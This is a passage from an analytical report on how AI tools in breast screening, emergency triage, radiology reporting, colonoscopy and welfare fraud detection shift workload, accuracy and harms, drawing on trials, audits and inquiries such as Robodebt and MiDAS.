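| Recalls per 1,000 | 19.4 → 20.9 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 30.9 → 24.6 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 14.5 → 14.6 | 32.6 → 30.7 | 23.9 → 16.3 |
| Share of recalls that were wrong | 74% → 70% | 85% → 82% | 77% → 66% |
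| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 → 1.55 | not reported | not reported |
| Readings per woman | 2.1 → 1.2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1.3 |
| Threshold for recall | not measured | not measured | not measured |

*The German rates are adjusted estimates. Readings in Germany and Denmark leave out discussions of doubtful cases.*

In MASAI, the gain went partly to finding more cancers and partly to reducing readings, while the number of women wrongly recalled stayed the same. In Germany, almost all of the gain went to detection. In Denmark, both readings and wrong recalls fell, at least compared with the year before. Vejborg said the main aim there was to reduce workload while "keeping quality indicators stable", so the region would have considered the project a success even if it had found no extra cancers.

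None of the three reduced radiologists' reading as far as the software would allow. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had looked at the examinations tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. However, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group. In Denmark, radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations. Vejborg explains that all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last screening, and that the radiologists had the earlier images for comparison but the software did not.

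Danish researchers simulated replacing radiologists entirely with Transpara on 114,421 past examinations, setting its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. False positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. A programme run this way would save all the reading time but spend much of it on recalls, since Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings.

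Other programmes have used AI to add checking. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes trials in which AI works alongside two radiologists and can send an examination to discussion even if both have passed it, which saves no reading time. In another Swedish trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers took women with normal mammograms whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% and randomly offered some of them an MRI scan, which can show cancers that an X-ray misses. Programmes cannot afford to give everyone an MRI, so the trial used AI's better ranking to choose a few women for the more expensive test.

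### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She gains nothing from the diagnosis and may go through surgery, radiation and years of worry. Her recall still counts as correct in the tables. If most of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI were overdiagnosed, the apparent gain would be a new kind of false positive.

Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and others of an older generation of detection software. With that software, detection of in situ cancers (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts or lobules) rose by 34%, but detection of invasive cancers did not rise. False positives also increased, and the software's benefits never justified its use.

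MASAI looks better. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of these than the group screened without AI. About half of the in situ increase was high-grade. Even if all 23 counted as mistakes, 28% of recalls in the AI group would have been correct, compared with 26% without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the extra detection suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

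The tumour types do not show whether the additional cancers reflect early detection or overdiagnosis. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which would be expected in either case. Only 21 of the 53 were of types other than luminal A, so up to 32 were luminal A, a subtype that usually grows slowly.

The interval cancers offer a partial check on how many of the 76 extra cancers were dangerous and fast-growing. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the other group. If all 76 extra cancers had been that dangerous, the difference should have been much larger, because many of them would otherwise have surfaced within two years. The other 65 must be some mixture of slower cancers that the next screening would have caught, harmless ones, and chance differences between the groups. More encouragingly, the AI group had 43 interval cancers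 other than luminal A, compared with 59 in the other group, although chance would produce so large a gap about one time in nine.

The results from Germany and Denmark are more concerning. In situ cancers made up 30% of the extra cancers detected in MASAI, but about half in Denmark and roughly 60% in Germany. In PRAIM, the rate of in situ cancers rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis, but point out that some in situ cancers would have become invasive by the next screening.

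The next screening round should help distinguish these possibilities. If AI mainly finds cancers early, women who had AI-supported screening should have fewer cancers in that round. If they do not, many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden and done no harm.

### Where the reading time went

Governments and health authorities decide which ages to invite and how often, so any rebound effect is likely to be small unless they change the policy, which they may well do. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines recommend screening from the age of 40 or 45 and up to 74, while Germany's programme covered women from 50 to 69 during the study. Adding five years at each end would raise the number of women by about half. At MASAI's rate of readings per woman, the larger programme would still need about a sixth fewer readings than the old one. But if the false-positive rate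 stayed the same, it would also wrongly recall about 50% more women. Whether expansion is a good use of the gain depends on how much the added age groups benefit from screening.

The pace of screening can also change. Denmark is supposed to screen women every two years, but the median interval had reached 2.7 years in the AI period, so there was a backlog. By Vejborg's figures, the Capital Region screened 63,682 women in the 13 and a half months before AI was introduced and 79,270 in the 13 and a half months after, an increase of 24%. Readings fell from about 127,000 to 105,000. Had the number of women screened stayed the same, readings would have fallen to about 84,000, so the extra screening used up roughly half of the saving.

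This looks like a partial rebound, though a benign one, since the extra women were already entitled to screening. The software may not have caused it, because the earlier period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic and screening would probably have picked up anyway. Reading mammograms is also only part of the work. Vejborg estimates that a visit takes six to ten minutes of a radiographer's time, and each reading one to three minutes of a radiologist's. If the region was short of radiographers or appointments, faster reading could do little for the women still waiting.

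The evidence on how the rest of the saved time is used consists mostly of stated intentions. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, Vejborg said that Denmark needed to reduce the workload because it had too few breast radiologists and a growing number of older women to screen. In RSNA News's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Lauritzen said that AI could help to "reprioritize the radiologist's workload". Lång reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening, but gives no figures on posts, waiting times or the hours radiologists now spend on other work.

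Reading time per case is also hard to interpret. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. It is unclear how much of that difference came from the tag, since normal images are easier to read and the study could not time radiologists working without AI. The 16 seconds is less than the 20 seconds B. said he gave each person Lavender selected, but fewer than one in 7,000 of the examinations tagged as normal led to a cancer diagnosis, and two radiologists looked at each.

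In Britain, the saved hours would go first to covering staff shortages. The country is short of almost 2,000 clinical radiologists, or 29%, according to O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London about a study of Google's screening software. Using the software as the second reader on old examinations cut readings by 32%. Deborah Cunningham, a radiologist and one of the researchers, expects the time to go to hands-on work such as needle biopsies. A service with so many vacancies can also save money by leaving posts empty instead of dismissing anyone, which would be hard to distinguish from the existing shortage.

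The same study gives a reason for caution about savings calculated from old images. When the researchers ran the software on 9,266 current cases in London, its recall rate was higher than the human readers' and above the study's target. The researchers adjusted its criteria after two weeks, but the rate remained higher than the radiologists'.

A programme can also use the gain to give women their results sooner. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) describes an evaluation in the Scottish health board NHS Grampian, which found that AI could increase detection by 10.4%, cut workload by more than 30%, and let women hear within three days instead of 14.

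A much larger British trial, EDITH, should provide better evidence. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that it aims to speed up diagnosis and free up radiologists. The trial plans to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres from May 2026 to November 2028, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). It will randomly assign each clinic day to ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI sorting much like MASAI's.

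EDITH sets a margin of no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. MASAI would not have met it, because although its recall rate rose by only 1.5 per 1,000, the confidence interval reached about 3.3. The British margin also includes recalls that find cancer, so a system that found two more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false recalls would use up the whole margin. Workload is a secondary measure, but the researchers plan to record reading time and AI's effect on the health service's capacity.

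## Emergency triage, radiology reports and colonoscopy

Health authorities decide how many women to invite for breast screening, but the number of cases is much less fixed elsewhere in a hospital. People arrive at the emergency department unannounced, doctors order X-rays when they want them, and one colonoscopy can lead to another a few years later. If software saves staff time in these settings, there is usually another patient waiting who could use it.

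### Sorting patients at the door

When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse assigns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to a doctor. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them quickly without a bed. Level 3 is for patients whose urgency is unclear, and they tend to wait longest.

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in one health system gave their nurses a decision-support system. It uses age, vital signs, the main complaint and known illnesses to estimate the risk that a patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It then recommends a triage level with an explanation, and the nurse can overrule it. Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) evaluated the system by comparing the 180 days before its introduction at each site with 180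 days afterwards. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) used the same visits to calculate how the change affected the hospitals' finances. Levin works for Danaher, a company that sells medical technology.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1–2 | 22,769 (27%) | 22,721 (25%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (49%) | 36,223 (40%) |
| Levels 4–5 | 19,934 (24%) | 32,300 (35%) |
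| Left before staff decided whether to admit or discharge them | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Median stay of the others | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

*Some figures are calculated from the published counts.*

These figures show that patients moved through faster. Nurses moved many patients out of the slow middle group and into the fast track, and the typical stay fell by 19 minutes, of which the researchers attribute about 16 to the software. The figures do not show whether fewer seriously ill patients were under-triaged, meaning rated less urgent than they were. Levin and colleagues do not report how many patients on levels 4 and 5 turned out to be seriously ill. About as many patients as before received level 1 or 2, although arrivals had risen by 9%. If the later patients were as ill as the earlier ones, about 2,200 fewer of them got a high level than expected. That is an improvement if nurses used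 to overrate the urgency of such patients, but dangerous if they did not.

The departments handled 7,795 more completed visits, a rise of 9.6%, with no added staff or space. Visits multiplied by the median stay, a rough measure of how full the departments were, rose by about 3%. At the old volume, shorter stays would have reduced this measure by 6%. The extra patients therefore used up all of the saved time and about half as much again, a rebound of nearly 150%.

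The software may not have caused that growth. An emergency department has little control over who walks in, and the earliest baseline period began in November 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people away from hospitals. The share of patients who left early hardly changed, so faster triage probably added few visits by persuading frustrated patients to stay. Nearly all of the increase came from more people arriving. Some of them might have come anyway, in which case the software stopped the queue from getting longer.

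Whatever the cause, the hospitals had a strong financial reason to welcome the extra patients. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues assume that 70% of an emergency department's costs, such as permanent staff and buildings, are fixed. On that assumption, the extra visits added $2.9 million in costs, or about $370 each, while an average visit brought in about $1,700. The estimated operating margin rose from 5.8% to 13.4%. If each extra visit had cost as much as an average one, the margin would not have changed.

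In the same model, a tool that speeds up care by 5% is worth up to $66 per visit to a hospital that fills the freed capacity with more patients, because the hospital is paid for each visit. The tool is worth only $8 per visit to a hospital whose patient numbers stay the same, which saves only some overtime and temporary labour. A company selling triage software therefore has good reason to advertise it as a way to see more patients.

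Patients probably gained too. They left sooner on average, and those whose care would otherwise have come later, or not at all, gained more. But Levin and colleagues did not measure benefits to patients, and there are few other studies. A systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies published between 2020 and 2025, the largest with 22,272 patients.

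### Faster radiology reports

Radiologists dictate a report on each X-ray for the doctor who ordered it. Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-based group of 12 hospitals, introduced software that drafts the report within seconds of the X-ray being taken. The radiologist then corrects and signs it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports written with these drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists.

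The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same period. However, radiologists had to select a template to see a draft, so some of the gain may reflect which images they chose to use it for.

Accuracy did not measurably change. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which involved AI, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The original radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. With so few corrections, the true rate could have halved or doubled, and corrections only cover mistakes that someone noticed. The Swedish breast screening trial set a stricter test, because its researchers decided beforehand how much worse the AI group's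 results could acceptably be.

So all of the measured gain was in time saved. Huang and colleagues calculate that the same reports would take about 67 radiologist shifts instead of 79. A hospital that kept all 79 shifts could produce about 18% more reports, and at an unchanged error rate it would also produce 18% more reports with errors. They present the time saving as a way to ease a worldwide shortage of radiologists, which suggests that many hospitals would choose more reports. The study did not examine whether Northwestern's radiologists went on to read more images per shift.

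Unlike most of the cases so far, the study by Huang and colleagues includes a useful measure of checking, which is how many words the radiologists changed. For a typical chest X-ray, the changes amounted to 31% of the length of the draft, and for other body parts 63%, so the radiologists were clearly not just signing the drafts. If edits fell sharply over the following years while the software stayed the same, that would be an early warning that radiologists had stopped reading the drafts closely. If the software improved, the same fall could be harmless, so someone would also have to recheck a sample of the images.

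Northwestern also tested using the drafts to improve safety. A second program searched them for signs of an unexpected collapsed lung, which can kill within hours. It ran on 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone. It flagged 78, of which 56 showed a collapsed lung, and it caught 24 of the 33 urgent cases it was meant to find. The flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of about 24 minutes to notify the doctors. In one case, the emergency department had sent a patient home with a large collapsed lung and called the patient back six hours later. A hospital using this check would have to review about one alert a day.

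AI drafts may also improve the reports of less experienced radiologists. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports had an average quality score of 4.36 when they worked from AI drafts, compared with 4.12 when they worked without them. A senior radiologist still revised every report before doctors used it.

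### More polyps and more follow-up

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps, because some types, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a low rate are more likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

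The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. The table converts the paper's figures to a common scale. The trials were too short to count cancers, so the bottom three rows come from a simulation of the following ten years.

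| Per 10,000 patients | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 3,670 | 4,470 | +800 |
| An advanced growth found | 1,150 | 1,270 | +120 |
| A polyp with no cancer potential found | 2,880 | 3,400 | +520 |
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | −11 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Patients who need follow-up colonoscopies | not given | not given | +635 |

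In trials that measured missed adenomas, polyp-detection software cut the share missed from 35% to 16%. But most of the extra polyps it finds are small, and it also leads doctors to remove more polyps that could never have become cancer. Each examination takes about half a minute longer. Unlike triage software or drafted reports, a better polyp detector creates work, most of it after the examination. In the simulation, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented.

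The 11 prevented cancers are also the least certain figure in the table. The simulation assumes that raising the detection rate reduces cancer as much as earlier data suggested, but those data compared doctors with different rates. A doctor who finds many adenomas unaided may also be more careful in other ways and find more of the dangerous ones. The additional adenomas found with software are smaller than average, so removing each one probably prevents less cancer. Similarly, in Dutch breast screening, an additional recall is less useful than the average recall.

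Follow-up examinations matter more when a clinic is full, because they take places from people waiting for their first. Among 1,443 patients who had ordinary diagnostic colonoscopies at four Polish centres, doctors found 14 cancers, or about 1%. If each of the 635 extra follow-up patients had one examination, they would fill places in which such a clinic would have found about six cancers. This comparison is crude, because those cancers would usually be found later and the simulation deals with screening. But a benefit of 11 cancers per 10,000 patients can shrink considerably when other patients are waiting. A clinic paid per procedure, however, would earn fees from the 635 follow-up patients.

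Results in everyday practice have been less consistent than the trial averages. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a later analysis of 48 trials, still found that several products raise the detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten doctors who each had more than ten years' experience, found a rate of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan at hospitals that already found many adenomas. Detection rose significantly only among people with a positive stool test. The gain came from tiny adenomas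 and led to more intensive follow-up.

### Three panels, three recommendations

In 2025 three expert panels considered largely the same evidence on computer-aided detection in colonoscopy and reached different conclusions. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in The BMJ, advised against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommended it for screening and follow-up examinations, after a vote of 13 to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) made no recommendation for or against it. The American and BMJ panels had collaborated on the evidence review, according to The Hospitalist (2025).

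The BMJ and ESGE panels made different assumptions about what patients want, so better statistics on polyps would not have settled their disagreement. Both recommendations are "weak", which means that a sensible patient could choose either way. The BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would not accept extra colonoscopies, anxiety and treatment for harmless polyps for a small and uncertain chance of avoiding cancer. Most of the ESGE panel thought patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept these burdens. According to ESGE, the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of what patients want from this software in particular, so both panels had to guess.

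The experts agree more about AI's effect on the number of procedures than about its effect on health. Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* reports that Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, was confident that AI would lead to more removals and more colonoscopies but less sure how far it would reduce cancer. Shahnaz Sultan, who also helped write the guideline, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that it needs to find those that are truly hard to see. The AGA expects the technology to improve and plans to update its advice, according to its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, which also lists the effect on access to colonoscopy among the questions that still need evidence.

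Sultan's point suggests that the next accuracy gain would be better used to distinguish dangerous polyps from harmless ones. That could reduce removals and follow-up, both of which will increase if detectors only find more polyps of every kind.

### When doctors work without the software again

The four Polish centres introduced AI polyp detection at the end of 2021, in a trial that used the software on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

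If the software caused this decline, the evidence in favour of AI is also harder to interpret. After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% on days with it and 22.4% on days without. A trial covering only those months would have appeared to show that AI improved detection, even though the same doctors had found more adenomas before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the gain in published trials may have arisen this way, because doctors in the comparison group had become used to AI.

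But the clinics also became busier at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed capacity, and the four centres filled it with patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even excluding the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors who examine many more patients may hurry. The records did not include how long each doctor spent looking, so the researchers could not separate the effect of hurrying from that of dependence on AI. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

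The suspension also shows how quickly waiting patients can fill spare capacity, even when AI plays no part. The centres gained room for more patients and used it within weeks.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall was not just a change over time, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot a polyp. It is more plausible that they paid less attention, like the recruiters and fact-checkers who put in less effort when they had better advice. In an experiment the researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues found no fall in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, so the doctors in their study seem to have missed mainly smaller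 ones.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The Norwegian percentages in the table are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

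| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*The Polish doctors still used AI on other days during the last period.*

Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly after the software was removed. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each examination, and three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. For experienced doctors, the result is precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would fit both studies, and would fit reduced attention better than lost skill.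 Even a temporary effect would still be a problem for a hospital that always has the software available and then loses it in a failure.

Only the inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it first to trainees and doctors early in their careers. A little evidence suggests that this would not leave them dependent on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than those who had trained without it.

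## Welfare fraud screening

Polish clinics filled their spare colonoscopy places from waiting lists. A welfare agency doesn't need a waiting list, because it already pays benefits to a large share of the population and decides how many recipients to check.

The simplest way to choose which claims to check is data matching, which compares what claimants have declared with tax files or other records and flags any difference. Agencies also write rules to flag circumstances that often accompany wrong payments. Some now use machine-learning models, which learn what incorrect past claims had in common and score each new claim, much as banks' software scores payments. A claim that scores above the threshold normally goes to an employee, who asks the claimant for evidence.

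Many wrong payments are honest mistakes. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), an estimated £6.8 billion was overpaid in Britain in 2025–26 through suspected fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' errors and £1.1 billion through officials' errors.

A wrong flag can harm the claimant far more than the agency. Figures in the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) imply that each review of a claim for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, costs the agency about £310. If the claimant doesn't supply evidence within two weeks, officials can suspend the payment, even if the claim was correct.

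### Accusations without accuracy

Two notorious systems, in Australia and Michigan, produced huge numbers of accusations without any accuracy gain. Volume can grow this way when checking a case costs the agency almost nothing.

In Australia, staff used to check differences between benefit and tax records by hand. From July 2015 the government replaced much of that work with a scheme now known as Robodebt. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, although the benefit depended on what the person had earned in each one.

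Suppose someone had no work for half a year, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no earnings, then earned A$26,000 from a job in the other half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000. Irregular pay was common. In 2014, about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who analysed benefit data for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme.

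The Australian legal journal LSJ reports the Commission's finding that Robodebt had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. At that pace, it would send over a million a year. In total, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

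The scheme was a budget measure, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so the government had a financial reason to expand it. Staff time no longer limited that expansion, because people who disputed a debt had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the government kept raising debts on averaging alone until November 2019. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

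Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. The agency was under pressure to recover money because a state audit had put the cost of its mistakes and undetected fraud at $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, or about 550 a week. In many of them, no employee checked the finding before the agency accused the claimant.

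The state later reviewed some of those cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reports that the agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people through the fully automated process. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 other cases in which staff had played some part. Halfway through, it had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 findings (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

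The error share was thus about half as large when staff were involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff involvement did not fix the underlying method. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter of a year, much as Robodebt did over a full year. A reversal also does not prove innocence, because the agency overturned these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers did not. The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

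These figures do not show how many people either government accused in a typical year beforehand, so the growth in volume is uncertain. The incentive is clearer, since an agency that spends a few dollars per notice and collects hundreds or thousands from some recipients can make money even when nearly all its notices are wrong.

### Amsterdam's attempt to investigate fewer people

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people by selecting them better. In 2021, the city began work on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each application and learned from past cases. The city said in its public register of algorithms that Smart Check chose applications better than its staff did. It also said the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic tested, including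 age, nationality and country of birth.

After early tests revealed bias, the city revised the Smart Check model to reduce it, then tried the system on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had given the journalists several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants. MIT Technology Review reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot and abandoned the project.

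A model can do well on old cases and badly on new ones because an agency usually learns the truth only about the people it chose to investigate. A model trained on the agency's records may partly learn whom staff used to suspect. That may have happened in Amsterdam, but models can also fail for other reasons, such as changes in how people apply.

The city had said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for its residents. Neither staff capacity nor a savings target decided the outcome. Robodebt also had a pilot, but the Australian government expanded it in later budgets.

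When the city stopped using the model, its staff went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city's own analysis had found that they treated most groups less equally than the model did. The pilot casts doubt on that analysis, but it doesn't show that the staff were even-handed.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to see every applicant in person before paying an advance. After it began accepting requests online, it received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million, the department's most senior official told Parliament (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

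Since May 2022 DWP has used a machine-learning model to score requests. If a score is above the threshold, the department withholds the money until a caseworker reviews the request. Caseworkers do not see the score or know whether the model flagged the case, and DWP also sends them some randomly chosen low-scoring requests. This prevents caseworkers from deferring to the software and gives DWP some information about the fraud the model misses.

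DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random comparison sample. It says this sample combines high-scoring and low-scoring requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that DWP sampled both groups at the same rate, so that the sample resembles all requests. If half the sample were high-scoring requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

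A rough estimate of how many flags are wrong requires figures besides the ratio, because 2.9 could mean 29% against 10% or 2.9% against 1%. In 2024–25 DWP paid about £0.8 billion in advances, and it estimates that between nothing and £60 million of this, or up to 7.5%, involved fraud or error. If random checks found fraud in 7.5% of requests, about 22% of the model's flags would be right. The model led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests in three years, or 2,300 a year, so it would also have flagged about 8,400 legitimate requests a year. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent, it would have flagged nearer 78,000 legitimate requests a year. The true fraud rate could also be above 7.5%, because the £60 million excludes fraud that DWP stopped before paying.

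DWP argues that better selection spares honest claimants, and this is true compared with random checks. At the 7.5% rate, DWP would have to check about 31,000 random requests to find the same 2,300 frauds, and about 29,000 of those requests would be legitimate. The model would spare some 20,000 honest people a year. The model and DWP's other controls spare far more compared with the old rule, which required everyone to attend an appointment. Wrongly flagged claimants also suffer much less harm than they did under Robodebt. The median delay for those the model wrongly flagged was one day, but a day matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

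The model has also saved little public money. Schofield put its direct savings at less than £5 million over three years and said that DWP's wider controls had prevented much more fraud. DWP cannot say what the model cost. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

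The burden also falls unevenly. The table compares each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44 and each nationality group with UK nationals, which are the department's reference groups.

| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

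An honest applicant aged 55 to 65 was therefore roughly three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one aged 35 to 44. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it should for older people and promised to retrain it.

The figures for foreigners are harder to judge. Flags on them were about as reliable as flags on UK nationals, which suggests that the model was not flagging them on much weaker evidence. But two groups can have equal hit rates even when the thresholds for flagging them differ, as in the example of police searches, and honest foreigners still faced more than twice as many checks as honest UK nationals. After private briefings from DWP, the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, concluded that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and took no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).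 Even without using nationality, a model can flag foreigners more often because of other details.

In all these figures, a flag counts as correct if a caseworker rejected the request, so an honest person who could not produce the right document would count as a fraudster. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis also found disparities by disability and marital status. DWP had too little data to test for bias by race or sex in the 2025 analysis.

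It is unclear what determines the number of flags. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. DWP published an official record of the model in December 2025 but withheld the scale of its use, saying the information could help criminals.

### A savings target and a million reviews

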